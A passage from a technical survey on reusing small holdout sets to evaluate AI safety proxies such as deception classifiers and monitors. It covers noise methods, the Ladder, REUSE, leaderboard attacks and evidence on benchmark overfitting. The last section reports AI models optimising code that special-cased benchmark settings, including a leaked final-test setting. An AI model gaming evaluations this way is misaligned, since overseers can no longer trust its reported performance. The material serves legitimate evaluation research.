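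A developer needs a larger holdout to get an answer to every query, not only to those that overfit. Using new cases for each of k queries requires a number of cases proportional to k. With suitable noise on each answer, the developer needs only about √k cases, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on the margin. Equivalently, as Hardt summarizes it, the number of permitted uses grows roughly as the square of the holdout's size.

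Another algorithm needs a sample that grows only with a power of log k, close to the rate for queries fixed in advance. But its running time is proportional to the number of possible cases, which is 2³⁰⁰ for data with 300 yes-or-no attributes.

Two papers show that this gap is hard to close. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive queries in general. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowers the limit to about n², which the noise method achieves.

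Steinke and Ullman's proof adapts a method for catching television pirates. A broadcaster sends each subscriber a slightly different watermarked copy of each episode. Some subscribers mix their copies and put the result online. By studying each leaked episode before sending out the next, the broadcaster can identify the pirates and cut them off one at a time. The analyst corresponds to the broadcaster, the sampled cases to the pirates, and the query answers to the leaked episodes. After about n² accurate answers, the analyst has worked out which cases are in the sample and can write a query on which the sample is badly unrepresentative.

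The result assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The attack uses encryption to prevent the algorithm from reading each query's values on cases outside the sample. It also needs cases with many attributes, because a sample that covers nearly all possible cases has no peculiarities to exploit. Steinke and Ullman give a second version without the cryptographic assumption, but it requires on the order of n² attributes.

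In both versions, the analyst is hostile and already knows the population. A developer who knew the population of deceptive transcripts wouldn't need a holdout. The lower bounds therefore rule out an efficient method that is safe for every analyst, but they don't predict what happens in ordinary tuning.

### A holdout of 400

For n = 400, the constants that the square-root rule leaves out matter more than the rule itself, so n² = 160,000 may be less ample than it sounds.

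With plain Laplace noise, the whole exchange must stay within ε = 0.109 to keep the 10.9-point margin. One query then needs noise of scale 2.3 points. Five queries need a scale of 11.4 points each, so noise alone throws one answer in 20 off by more than 34 points. Splitting the holdout is simpler and clearly better here, because if the developer cuts it into five sets of 80 and uses each once, every answer has a margin of 15.2 points with no added noise.

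The guarantee is no better for the Thresholdout example. That exchange was 1-differentially private by the lemma in Dwork and colleagues' full paper, so the transfer theorem only limits the gap between holdout score and true accuracy to 100 points, the largest gap possible. To reduce ε to 0.109 with a budget of two, the developer would have to raise σ from 1 point to 9. The noise in the comparison step would then have a scale of 37 points, and Thresholdout could no longer distinguish an overfitted classifier from a good one.

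Allowing δ above zero doesn't help. For that case, Dwork and colleagues use a theorem by Kobbi Nissim and Uri Stemmer, which gives an error bound of 13ε but requires a minimum sample size. With 400 cases, meeting that minimum requires ε above 0.1 for any δ, so the bound is over 130 percentage points.

The full paper's simplest guarantee requires a holdout of about 460,000 transcripts to keep each answer within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence, with a budget of six. A developer could instead split that many transcripts into about 2,500 separate holdouts of 185, each with the same 10-point margin. Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants over tight ones, so 460,000 overstates what the method needs, but reducing it to 400 would take more than a thousandfold improvement.

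Noise can still help on a small holdout. It cut the coin-flip vote's gain from 21 points to about 5. But a developer who adds it to a holdout of 400 is relying on experiments and common sense, and shouldn't describe the result as a guarantee.

### Subsampling instead of added noise

Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, found a simpler source of noise, random sampling, that can replace the designed noise. The holdout's keeper answers each query by scoring the classifier only on some holdout cases drawn at random. For T queries that each use w cases and have |Y| possible answers, a holdout of the order of w√(T|Y|) cases is enough, whereas using w fresh cases for each query would require wT.

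Differential privacy can't explain why subsampling works. The smallest possible query draws one transcript at random and reports whether the classifier got it right. Suppose the classifier is right on exactly one of the n transcripts in S, and S′ is S with that transcript removed. The answer "right" then has probability 1/n on S and zero on S′. Multiplying zero by e^ε still gives zero, so δ must be at least 1/n, and under the usual theory, only about n such queries are guaranteed to be safe. Blanc shows that about n² are safe. Differential privacy considers the removal of the worst-case transcript, whereas Blanc averages over all n possible removals, only one of which removes the transcript the classifier gets right.

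Blanc also bounds how much information the answers reveal about the holdout, with a small explicit constant. Suppose the developer scores each version on 25 random draws from the 400 transcripts. Twenty queries use 500 draws, so the answers reveal at most 4 × 500/400 = 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A standard inequality then limits the average bias of whatever the developer builds next to √(5/800), or 7.9 points. For 200 queries, the limit is 25 points.

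These figures are low enough to be useful, unlike those from the transfer theorem. But they are averages over many possible holdouts, so a single unlucky developer could do worse, and ordinary sampling error adds to the total. For a classifier that gets 90% of the holdout right, a score from 25 draws has a standard deviation of 6 points, which is too imprecise to choose between two similar versions. Twenty separate sets of 20 transcripts would be nearly as precise and have no adaptive bias. Subsampling becomes attractive when the developer wants many more than 20 looks and can accept rough answers.

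### Using what the developer already knows

The lower bounds apply to methods that must work for every population. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) avoids them by assuming that the developer can already sample from a known population close to the true one. The true population must be "dense" in the known one, meaning that no case is more than 1/λ times as likely in the true population as in the known one. Huh's algorithm then runs efficiently and needs a sample that grows only with log T, where T is the number of queries.

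The algorithm resembles Thresholdout but uses a running summary in place of the training data. When the summary agrees with the holdout, the algorithm answers from the summary. Otherwise, it returns a rounded holdout value and corrects the summary. Corrections are capped at a fixed number, so the holdout can influence only a limited number of answers.

In one of Huh's examples, which fits safety proxies rather well, the inputs come from a known source, only the labels are unknown, and λ is 1/2. A developer can often generate as many conversations as they like from the model under test and pay only for the labels. But the required sample also grows with the fourth power of 1/ε, where ε here is the permitted error. For answers within 10 points of the true accuracy, the cap is 6,400 corrections, which is 16 times the number of transcripts in the example holdout. So far, the result shows only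 what is possible in principle. Huh also notes that a public sample of inputs isn't enough, because the method needs a way to generate them.

### Counting the rounds

How much protection a developer needs depends less on the number of queries than on how many times an answer feeds into a later query. The coin-flip vote has only two rounds, one for the 200 classifiers and one for the vote. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) presents AdaptFun, a tool that computes an upper limit on the number of rounds from the code of an analysis. It traces which queries depend on the results of others and finds the longest chain.

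The best defence varies with the number of rounds. In the largest test of a two-round analysis, the typical error was 0.050 without protection, 0.040 with Thresholdout, 0.031 with Gaussian noise and 0.028 with data splitting. For a logistic regression that adjusts itself over many rounds, splitting only reduced the error from 0.216 to 0.209, while noise reduced it to 0.014. A rough rule based on AdaptFun's count of the rounds picked the best method in most tests. The count was accurate for most of the 25 programs tested, but AdaptFun overestimated the rounds in a few and was too slow for three with deeply nested loops.

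With a holdout of 400 transcripts, counting rounds is useful even without AdaptFun. A developer who plans to test 200 ingredients, combine the best ones and test the result needs two rounds, so they can use 200 transcripts for the first and save the other 200 for the second. The final score then has a margin of 9.6 points, however they combined the ingredients. AdaptFun can't count rounds that happen outside the code, such as when a person reads the results and has an idea, or when a language model proposes each change after seeing the last score. In these cases, the only safe assumption is that every query is a new round.

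## Returning only pass or fail: the Ladder, description length and error budgets

Whoever runs the holdout can also protect it by giving shorter answers instead of noisier ones. If a developer hears only "pass" or "fail", each query reveals at most one bit, and a few bits aren't enough to fit a classifier closely to the holdout's 400 conversations. The coin-flip vote needed 200 bits, one per classifier, to reach 71%.

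### Counting the possible answers

Researchers call the full sequence of answers a developer has received the transcript (not to be confused with the conversation transcripts in the holdout). Suppose a developer will ask ten pass/fail questions. Before anyone draws the holdout, the developer could in principle write down a complete plan that specifies which classifier to test first, which to test next after a pass or after a fail, and so on, including any random choices. Ten answers can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different transcripts, and each leads to one final classifier under the plan.

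The holdout labels determine which of the 1,024 classifiers the developer ends up with, but not which classifiers are on the list. The Bonferroni correction, which failed for the coin-flip vote, therefore works again, with the number of possible transcripts, N, in place of the number of classifiers. The margin for every classifier on the list is

ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

The argument holds as long as such a plan exists, even though no real developer writes one. Bertran and colleagues state the result in terms of description length. If someone who has never seen the holdout could rebuild the classifier from a short message, the classifier can't have overfitted the holdout by much.

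With 400 conversations and ten pass/fail answers, the 95% margin is 11.5 points, compared with 6.8 for a single test of a locked classifier. Returning ten exact scores instead widens the margin to 28 points, because an accuracy on 400 conversations can take 401 values, which allows 401¹⁰ possible sequences of scores.

The formula also shows how much feedback a holdout can support. A developer with 400 conversations who wants to know the final accuracy to within 10 points can allow at most 74 transcripts, which is enough for six pass/fail answers.

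The developer can ask many more questions if nearly all the answers are predictable. Suppose they submit up to 50 versions and stop at the first pass. They reach the 30th version only if the first 29 failed, so there is only one possible 30th version, and 50 possible versions in all. The margin is therefore 9.7 points, the same as for 50 classifiers fixed in advance. The developer has to set the pass mark beforehand, at about 90% if they want to conclude from a pass that true accuracy is at least 80%.

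As with noisy answers, the guarantee fails if the developer learns about the holdout by any other route. It also fails if the developer chooses the query limit after seeing the answers.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, on which entrants want to see a number and not just a verdict. In terms of accuracy, it works like this:

1. Choose a step size η. There is no best score yet, so the first classifier always sets one.
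2. When a classifier arrives, compute its accuracy on the holdout.
3. If that is more than η above the published best score, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

Here are five versions of the deception classifier with a step size of 2 points.

| Version | Accuracy on the holdout | Needed to beat | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
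| 1 | 90.0% | – | 90% |
| 2 | 91.5% | 92% | 90% |
| 3 | 92.25% | 92% | 92% |
| 4 | 93.75% | 94% | 92% |
| 5 | 94.5% | 94% | 94% |

After submitting version 4, the developer learns only that it didn't beat the published score by more than 2 points. Small gains can still add up, because version 4's improvement counts toward the margin that version 5 needs.

The published score can rise by η only about 1/η times. Anyone who knows the developer's plan can therefore reconstruct the whole transcript from a short list of when the score changed and what it changed to. The list's length grows with the logarithm of the number of queries, k. Blum and Hardt conclude that the Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), whereas the error of plain scores can grow like √(k/n). They also prove that no method can do better than √(log k / n). Hardt (2017) narrowed the gap in *Climbing a shaky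 ladder* with a randomised version whose error shrinks like 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3).

This doesn't contradict the hardness results of Hardt, Steinke and Ullman, because the Ladder guarantees less. The published score is close to the true accuracy of the best version so far, but the developer gets no estimate for any version that fell short.

Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against their boosting attack with 4,000 hidden labels. They used a variant that sets its own step size, at roughly one standard error of the difference between the new classifier and the best one. An ordinary leaderboard, which rounds scores to five decimal places, greatly overstated the final classifier's performance. The Ladder overstated it only by about as much as chance alone would produce for the best of the random classifiers. A random classifier rarely beats the record once a few others have raised it. Among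 200 random classifiers, only about six would set a new record, so the attacker would have about six useful votes to combine instead of 200.

They also re-ran a Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, and the Ladder barely changed the ranking. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the result is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to honest entrants, but it doesn't show that the Ladder was needed.

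The guarantee weakens if several teams each run their own Ladder on the same holdout and share what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) analyses the equivalent case of one entrant with M accounts and finds that a sample size proportional to M is enough to control the error. An AI company with five teams working on deception classifiers would do better to run one Ladder for all of them.

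On a small holdout, the original Ladder's guarantee is too weak to be useful. With 50 queries, 400 conversations and a step size of 10 points, Blum and Hardt's count of the transcripts gives a margin of about 34 points before adding the 10-point step.

### Fifty queries and seven improvements

Bertran and colleagues' simpler version reports only whether a classifier beat the best so far. It stops after 50 queries or seven improvements, limits they chose in advance. The first classifier always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. By the seventh improvement, the developer has learned from the holdout only which six of the other 49 queries also produced one. There are C(49, 6) = 13,983,816 possibilities, far fewer than the 2⁵⁰ sequences of 50 unrestricted pass/fail answers.

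To cover all seven improvements at once, Bertran and colleagues split the 5% risk equally among them. The margin for the seventh improvement is then √(ln(2 × 13,983,816 × 7/0.05)/2n).

| Improvement | Possible transcripts | Margin, n = 5,000 | Margin, n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points | 8.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points | 10.9 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points | 13.9 points |
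| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points | 16.6 points |

With 5,000 cases, a developer can try 50 versions, adapt to every answer, and know the final version's accuracy to within 5 points. With 400 cases, a final score of 90% only shows that true accuracy is above about 73%. Bertran and colleagues also give a sharper bound for percentages far from 50%, which puts true accuracy between 77% and 97%. If the developer tracks sensitivity on the 200 deceptive conversations instead, the simpler bound gives a margin of 23.5 points.

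These margins are wide but guaranteed. About 1,100 conversations would reduce the seventh margin to 10 points, whereas Thresholdout's simplest guarantee required 460,000 for the same precision. The developer can also narrow the margin by allowing fewer improvements. With a limit of three, the last margin on 400 conversations is 12.2 points.

Bertran and colleagues' agents did at least as well with one-bit answers as with full scores, so showing a developer less may not slow progress. For a holdout of a few hundred cases, I therefore expect short answers and a strict limit to be a better default than adding noise.

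### Testing each change: REUSE

Sun and colleagues designed REUSE to answer the narrower question of whether a new version is really better than the current one. In each round, the developer submits up to K candidates. The holdout's keeper compares each with the current version and reports only which candidate, if any, replaces it. The developer can use separate development data freely.

The comparison is a paired sign test. It ignores every conversation that both classifiers get right or both get wrong, and counts the rest as wins or losses for the candidate. If the candidate is no better than the current version, it has at most a 50% chance of winning each of these disagreements. Suppose a new deception classifier corrects 18 of the old one's errors and makes 6 new ones. If it were no better than the old one, the chance of at least 18 wins in 24 would be at most 1.1%, so this result would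 be good evidence of improvement if this were the only comparison.

In a long search it isn't, so REUSE divides the permitted risk α among all the comparisons that could ever arise. By round t, if the keeper has accepted p candidates, those acceptances could have fallen in C(t−1, p) different sets of rounds, with K possible winners each time. That makes C(t−1, p) × K^p decision histories, each leading to K new comparisons. Each comparison gets the share

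δ = α / [ t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1) ]

The first two factors in the denominator spread the risk over rounds and acceptances so that the total never exceeds α, however long the search runs. For any given history, the candidates don't depend on the holdout, so each test is valid. So, with probability at least 1 − α, every accepted change is a true improvement.

REUSE allocates half of each share to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the improvement. The table applies this to 400 conversations, with α = 5%, one candidate per round and 24 disagreements.

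| Round | Accepted so far | Required p-value | Wins and losses needed | Gain on the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6% | 19 and 5 | 3.5 points |
| 4 | 1 | 0.007% | 22 and 2 | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 2 | 0.00005% | 24 and 0 | 6.0 points |

The classifier with 18 wins and 6 losses fails even in the first round. With eight candidates per round, a candidate in round 10 would need at least 30 wins and no losses. A classifier that is right on 90% of the holdout makes only 40 errors, so its successor would have to correct three-quarters of them without making any new errors.

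Sun and colleagues estimate the smallest true improvement that REUSE can reliably detect as √(2d ln(2/δ)/n), where d is the share of cases on which the two versions disagree. With 400 conversations, a d of 10% and one candidate per round, this is about 5 percentage points in the first round and 8.5 in the tenth round after two acceptances. With 10,000 conversations, the tenth-round figure falls to 1.7 points. Some loss of sensitivity is unavoidable, because Sun and colleagues prove that, for a class of similar threshold rules, an adaptive developer can force a false acceptance if the thresholds rise much more slowly.

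REUSE also certifies only that each version beats the last, not that the final one is good enough to use. To check the final version, the developer can again count the possible histories of acceptances and rejections. With one candidate per round, a limit of ten rounds and three acceptances allows 176 histories, so the final classifier's accuracy on 400 conversations has a margin of 10.5 points.

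### The forest-cover experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE in the 200-round search described earlier. The task was to distinguish one type of tree cover from six others in Covertype, a public dataset about forest land. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed the changes. The researchers repeated the search with 30 random seeds and counted an accepted change as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 separate cases. These are the totals for an evaluation set of 2,000 cases.

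| Method | Accepted changes | False | Average final gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite (builds on one of the four best versions) | 429 | 89 (20.7%) | 6.72 points |
| Highest score of the round | 390 | 75 (19.2%) | 7.04 points |
| Bonferroni correction | 38 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 points |

With 10,000 cases, REUSE again accepted no false changes, this time out of 177. The Bonferroni method nearly caught up, gaining 6.90 points to REUSE's 7.19.

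Taking the highest score led to as good a final classifier as REUSE did, so the false acceptances did little lasting damage here. REUSE's advantage is that the developer can trust each accepted change, but it guarantees much less than the total gain. With 2,000 cases, adding up the guaranteed minimum gain for each step certified 0.9 of the 7 points on average, and comparing the final version directly with the first certified 3.1.

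The large development set also contributed to this result. REUSE's proposer could build up changes on 20,000 development cases and submit them once they looked convincing. In a follow-up with ten new seeds, it consulted the evaluation set only about four times per run. A variant that consulted it every round accepted one change per run with 2,000 cases, compared with 3.2 for the main version. A developer who has 400 labelled conversations and little else can't screen candidates this well.

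The final test still matters when screening is poor. Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 cases, relaxed the screening and ran ten more searches with an evaluation set of 10,000. REUSE rejected all nine useless candidates that passed the screening. When they removed its final test, six false changes were accepted.

### When there are many ways to be best

The Ladder works because a new version rarely beats the best one by a clear margin. That depends on everyone agreeing what "best" means, and for safety proxies they seldom do. One operator may care most about missed deception and another about false alarms.

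Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, analyse a leaderboard with several criteria, where users can ask for the best score so far under any weighting of the criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the required sample size still grows only with log k. But it grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches the order of √k, the same order needed to answer every adaptive query with noise. About log k criteria are enough to reach that order, so the Ladder's advantage can disappear quickly as criteria are added.

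Their three-point example shows why. If its two criteria are the rates of misses and false alarms, it describes these three classifiers, submitted in order:

| Classifier | Misses | False alarms | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 50% |

B beats A by 10 points on the average. C is no better than A on the average, but beats both A and B by at least 30 points if only false alarms count. A leaderboard that uses the average would report A and B, whereas one that allows any weighting has to report all three.

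Frontier capacity is the length of the longest sequence of versions in which each new version beats all earlier ones by a set margin under some allowed weighting. In the example, it is at least three for a margin of 10 points. With a single score and a margin of 5 points, it is 21, because a score between 0 and 100 can improve by 5 points at most 20 times. With the same margin, it is 121 if users can rank versions on any one of six criteria but can't combine them. If they can use any weighting, frontier capacity grows exponentially with the number of criteria, even for a fixed margin of about 2 points.

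A developer can exploit such a sequence by attaching a different experiment to each version and asking for the weighting under which the newest version wins. The leaderboard then has to report that version's score, which reveals the result of the experiment, so reporting only the best score hides nothing. Allouah and Duchi prove that naming the winner without giving a score carries the same √k penalty when there are enough criteria. The developer can submit a version with a known score alongside the one they want to measure, see which wins, and repeat with different known scores to narrow down the unknown one.

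The Frontier Ladder releases a version's results only if that version improves on earlier versions by a margin under at least one allowed weighting, and it adds noise to both the decision and the results. Frontier capacity is smaller when the allowed weightings are few or closely related, so the method needs fewer cases.

### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four public benchmarks, each with between five and ten criteria. They picked two language models with different strengths and built "routers", each of which uses a random rule to send every prompt to one model or the other. They submitted 2,048 routers to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the other benchmarks. After seeing the leaderboard's feedback, they combined the successful routers by majority vote, much like the coin-flip vote. They ran 250 trials.

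With single-score feedback, the attacker saw a score only when a router set a new overall record. With multi-criteria feedback, the attacker saw a router's results on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on one. A trial's gap is the largest difference during the trial between the best published score and the best score on held-out data, and the table gives the 90th percentile across trials. A false winner is a final router that came first on the reused data but not on the held-out data.

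| Benchmark | Gap, several criteria | Gap, single score | False winners, several criteria | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95.2% | 48.5% |

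The single-score results are poor too, partly because this leaderboard published every new record, however small the improvement. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 8.4% with a single score but only to 66.8% with several criteria. Larger margins blocked more false winners but can also hide real improvements.

These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. The constants in their theory are also too loose to determine whether six criteria are too many for a particular holdout.

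### Safety proxies with several criteria

A monitor that must limit false alarms and catch five categories of harm has six criteria. Tehabsim and colleagues' advice to report sensitivity separately for each kind of attack is sound for a final report. During development, however, that breakdown gives the developer many more ways to find a version that looks best by luck. The keeper can withhold the breakdown until the developer has locked the proxy, and answer earlier queries using one rule fixed in advance. The rule might count one miss as heavily as ten false alarms, or pass a version only if it meets a minimum standard in every category.

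If each answer is a single pass or fail, the counting bound holds however many criteria go into the rule. To also get a margin for each criterion, the developer multiplies N by the number of criteria. Small categories are a bigger problem. If the 200 harmful conversations in a holdout fall into five categories of 40, the margin on each category's sensitivity is 26 points for a single test of a locked monitor and 35 points after six pass/fail answers.

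Fixing the rule in advance also means that some useful versions will fail. A keeper who weights misses and false alarms equally would reject classifier C, even though an operator with very few human reviewers might prefer it to B. The developer therefore has to find out what the operator needs before the first query, because changing the rule after seeing the answers would bring back the problem that fixing it was meant to prevent.

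## Why much-reused benchmarks have overfitted so little, and whether safety proxies are alike

Noise, one-bit answers and query limits all cost the developer information, so it matters how much damage an unprotected holdout does in practice. The argument that reuse ruins a holdout needs four premises:

- Developers score many versions on the same cases, and earlier scores shape later versions.
- The versions within their reach differ enough for some to score well by luck.
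- Developers act on differences in score that are small enough to be luck.
- The holdout is small enough, given the number of queries, for the luck to add up to a large error.

Machine-learning researchers have reused their test sets. They competed on the same few image benchmarks for almost a decade, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on the test set as common practice. But two large studies in 2019 found little of the damage the argument predicts, so at least one of its other premises must usually fail.

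### New images for old benchmarks

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. They tried to repeat the original procedure exactly. For ImageNet, they took photos uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at around the same time, and paid crowd workers to check them under the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students on the team took the role of the students who had labelled the first version. The team collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and tested a decade's worth of classifiers on them.

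| Benchmark | Classifier | Old images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best on the old images | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet | Best on the old images | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (an early neural network) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

Classifiers' accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the old one, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set, but their ranking hardly changed. Later classifiers widened their lead, since each point gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set.

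Some of that extra gain comes from the accuracy scale, on which classifiers near 100% have little room to differ. Recht and colleagues got a better fit by converting each accuracy to a position on a bell curve. On that scale, the classifiers they list all drop by similar amounts, between 0.42 and 0.47 standard deviations on CIFAR-10 and between 0.31 and 0.36 on ImageNet. One would expect this if the new images were simply harder. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out adaptive overfitting that affects every classifier equally.

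"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" gives direct evidence that the difficulty of the images affects accuracy. For each image, the researchers recorded the share of crowd workers who agreed that it belonged to its class. In their main new test set, the average share was 73%, close to the original's 71%, and accuracy was an average of 11.8 points lower than on the original. In another version, they used only the images that workers had picked most often. The average share was 93%, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. The researchers had checked the labels in both versions by hand, so changing which correctly labelled images they included moved the scores by about 14 points.

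### 120 competitions

Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner test because nobody has to re-create the data. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Competitors submit predictions for both without knowing which case is in which, and see only their public score until the competition ends. Since both parts come from the same population, distribution shift can't explain a gap between the two scores. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared these scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

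"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" focuses on the 34 Kaggle competitions that used plain accuracy. Across all submissions, public and private scores stayed close together in every competition but one, where the split between public and private test data wasn't truly random. Overfitting should be worst among the top 10% of submissions, but even there the gaps were typically less than a percentage point. In one competition with 24,532 submissions, the top public scores were about one point too high.

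A stricter test did find signs of overfitting. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the one they saw. Improbably large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top submissions, and least common among each team's first submission. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern. However, the calculation treats similar submissions as independent, and with nearly 200,000 test cases even a trivial gap is statistically significant. There may well have been some overfitting, but too little to matter much to anyone using the scores.

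Few of these competitions resemble a safety holdout in size. Of the 34, Roelofs and colleagues list only six with a public set of fewer than 500 cases, and they set aside three of those as outliers with very small test sets. A gap between public and private scores in such a small competition doesn't prove overfitting, because with 209 cases in each set, a classifier that is 80% accurate can easily score 7 points higher on one than on the other by chance. The reassuring evidence comes mostly from test sets with thousands of cases.

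Automated tuning also usually causes little or no overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed large collections of runs in which software searched for a model's best settings. The search caused no overfitting in about 60% of runs and usually only mild overfitting in the rest, but in some runs it chose settings that did worse on new data than the defaults.

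### Four explanations

One explanation is that the versions people try are too similar for their scores to differ much by luck. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) proved tighter error bounds for models that mostly make the same predictions. If two classifiers agree on 95% of cases, only the other 5% can produce a difference in score. The coin-flippers agreed on only half the cases, which made them unusually good at extracting information. Recht and colleagues noticed that the neural networks they tested on CIFAR-10 shared many errors, but didn't think their results favoured any one explanation.

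Feldman and colleagues suggested that having many classes makes a benchmark harder to overfit. With two labels, a wrong answer reveals the right one, which is why the developer could reverse the low-scoring coin-flippers, but with a thousand labels it rules out only one. This may have limited overfitting on ImageNet, but it can't be the only reason benchmarks have overfitted so little, because Kaggle's competitions included two-class problems such as telling cats from dogs.

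Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers informally follow something like the Ladder algorithm, building on a result only when it clearly beats the previous best. Allouah and Duchi showed through attacks that this protection against overfitting can weaken when there are several criteria.

The explanation with the most direct experimental support is that successful methods can be described briefly. Arora and Zhang proposed it in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). They imagine a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing that could have come from reusing the test set. If this referee can rebuild a model from a few lines of description, the counting bound uses the length of that description, however many experiments led to it.

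### Rebuilding models from 32 tokens

A human referee can't forget what the field has learned from a benchmark, but a fresh copy of an AI agent has no information about an earlier run except what its prompt contains. Bertran and colleagues used this to test the short-description explanation on their eight tasks, which ranged from image classification to reward modelling.

For each task, an "explorer" agent trained one model after another and saw only their validation scores. Every time a model set a new record, a second agent summarised the explorer's strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent, the "reproducer", then tried to match the result using only this summary and the training data.

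The reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 checkpoints. The three failures were all on image tasks, and allowing 64 tokens didn't increase the number of successes. To check that the summaries mattered, Bertran and colleagues gave some agents blank summaries on six tasks. These agents did about as well as the explorer's first attempt but not nearly as well as its later ones. For one language model, the researchers shortened the summary further. It still worked at 16 tokens but failed at 8, which left no room for details such as the batch size.

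The explorers also succeeded on all eight tasks with one-bit answers, which supports the same conclusion. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the explorers were mostly choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in a single bit. On the five classification tasks, the models selected in these one-bit runs had validation scores within 1.9 points of their scores on data the explorers never saw.

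If short recipes explain the lack of overfitting, an overfitted result should be hard to reproduce from a short recipe. Bertran and colleagues tested this on the runs described earlier, in which explorers with direct access to the validation examples overfitted by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints. They had made overfitting easier on five of the tasks by shrinking the validation set, to 200 examples on one task, and had also added wrong labels on two of those five. At each of the 38 overfitted checkpoints, the reproducers, now with 128 tokens, failed to come within 5% of the explorer. They also failed at 6 of the other 64.

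This strongly supports the prediction but doesn't yet provide a dependable test for safety proxies. In every task, the explorers overfitted by training on the validation data, which is much cruder than picking up the data's quirks through scores. The 10% cut-off is also generous. A deception classifier that scored 90% on validation data and 82% on new data would count as honest, because 90 is only 9.8% more than 82.

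### When the search learns the benchmark

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) reports a less reassuring experiment. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rewrote small graphics-chip programs to make them run faster. In each round, the testing software timed the new program on a few fixed settings, sent the model detailed results, and kept the program if it beat the previous best. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego timed the best program on a setting that the search had not used. Of the 53 best programs that were at least 5% faster than the original on the benchmark, 16 had improvements that did not carry over to the new setting.

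Nine of the 16 had what Gallego calls a fingerprint, meaning they treated the benchmark's settings differently from all others. For example, Opus noticed that a calculation always used polynomials of degree 2 and wrote a special route for them. Its program became eight times faster on the benchmark but 10% slower than the original at degree 3. Two more winners gave wrong answers on the new setting, and three relied on a strategy that suited only the benchmark's data. The remaining two were harmless, because the hardware was already running close to full speed.

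Nobody had asked the models to game the benchmark, and the instructions explicitly required general-purpose code. Opus followed them literally, since its program read the degree when it ran and then chose the fast route. Three task descriptions had also accidentally revealed the setting reserved for the final test. Four winning programs included special code for that setting and passed, so the 16 failures understate the problem. When Gallego removed the disclosures and reran the searches, this special code disappeared.

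The 30% failure rate is a rough estimate because it comes from one chip and one search per model and task. The final setting was also of a different kind from those in the benchmark, so some of the failures reflect distribution shift. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how such failures arise than of how often they occur.

Gallego's mathematical analysis helps to explain why Bertran and colleagues saw nothing similar. Gallego proves that one-bit comparisons are enough to inflate a score at the √(k/n) rate if a program can recognise which test setting it faces. Recognising settings gains very little when no setting is common enough to be worth guessing. Gallego's agents faced a few cases that they could identify, whereas Bertran and colleagues' agents faced thousands of varied cases that they couldn't see.

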